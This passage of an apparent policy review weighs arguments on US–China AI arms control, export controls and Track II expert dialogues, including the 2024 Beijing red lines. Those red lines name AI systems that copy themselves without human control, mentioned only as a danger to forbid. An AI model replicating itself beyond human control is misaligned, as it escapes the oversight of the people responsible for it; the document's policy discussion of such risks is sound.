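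McGuire's theory that a weaker rival is more willing to accept limits has little historical support. The Soviet Union rejected a missile freeze in 1964, when it was far behind, and agreed to limits after it had caught up. Brazil's nuclear officials also became easier to persuade once Brazil, like Argentina, could enrich uranium. If the American lead grew and China became less willing to discuss limits, that would be strong evidence against the theory. McGuire is probably right, however, that the Cuban missile crisis did much to produce the 1963 accords, and concedes that a dialogue could lay the foundation for later negotiations.

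Dodge and Hochberg reject such negotiations and would rely on denying China technology. They cite estimates that the advantage the United States and its allies hold in chips and manufacturing tools has a half-life of five to ten years. They admit that smuggling and cloud services already provide ways around the export controls. If Chinese companies kept up even after Washington had closed those gaps, denial would no longer be an alternative to an agreement.

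Their claim that China wants AI arms control so it can cheat also seems to conflict with McGuire's view that China is extremely unlikely to accept meaningful limits. Both could be right if China wants rules that nobody can check and would refuse inspections. Washington could test this by offering a limit with inspections of data centres in both countries. If China accepted and admitted the inspectors, both views would need revising.

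According to a note at the end of their article, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section on the state of AI, and the section's ideas and structure came from a conversation between Claude and one of the human authors. That section is therefore weaker evidence of what the two specialists independently believe than the rest of the article is.

R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* accepts talks but opposes signing anything. The Washington think tank takes the building-block theory seriously as a danger, warning that productive dialogue can drift into binding limits, which would hurt whichever country complied with them. Its examples are the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. Neither is a good example, because the United States opened the 1921 naval conference by proposing that the great powers scrap battleships, and it had renounced biological weapons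 before the convention existed. American and Chinese officers have also held maritime talks on and off since 1998, and these have not led to limits on any weapons.

### Unofficial talks as a source of proposals

Many of these ideas come from Track II dialogues, in which scholars, scientists and retired officials meet without representing their governments. Brookings and Tsinghua CISS started theirs in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to the Tsinghua report. Yaqi Li writes in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) that private foundations fund the dialogue, which helps explain why it continued when official contacts stopped. The dialogue's most tangible product is a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side.

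A separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together leading AI scientists. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on five red lines, including AI systems that copy themselves without human control and AI that helps develop weapons. Andrade builds on that statement by proposing that both countries test new models for dangerous abilities before release.

These dialogues are good at producing proposals, but Li thinks the proposals seldom reach policymakers. In Washington, the people who attend the dialogues mostly work in different circles from those who brief Congress on competition with China. There is no procedure for passing the glossary's definitions to the US standards agency. Chinese experts work closer to their government, which gives them more influence but leaves their American counterparts unsure whether they are hearing independent opinions. Li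 suggests appointing people to take the results to standards bodies, having participants brief officials regularly and recruiting participants into government.

The Track II record supports the idea that experts can come to agree on the danger. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who has taken part in the talks for seven years, discusses the two sides' shared concern about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks. But the Brookings–Tsinghua talks began more than four years before the first official AI meeting and continued through the two-year gap after it, so the experts did not need small official agreements to bring them together. The experts' influence on governments would be easier to trace if negotiators used the glossary to define the incidents that each side must report.
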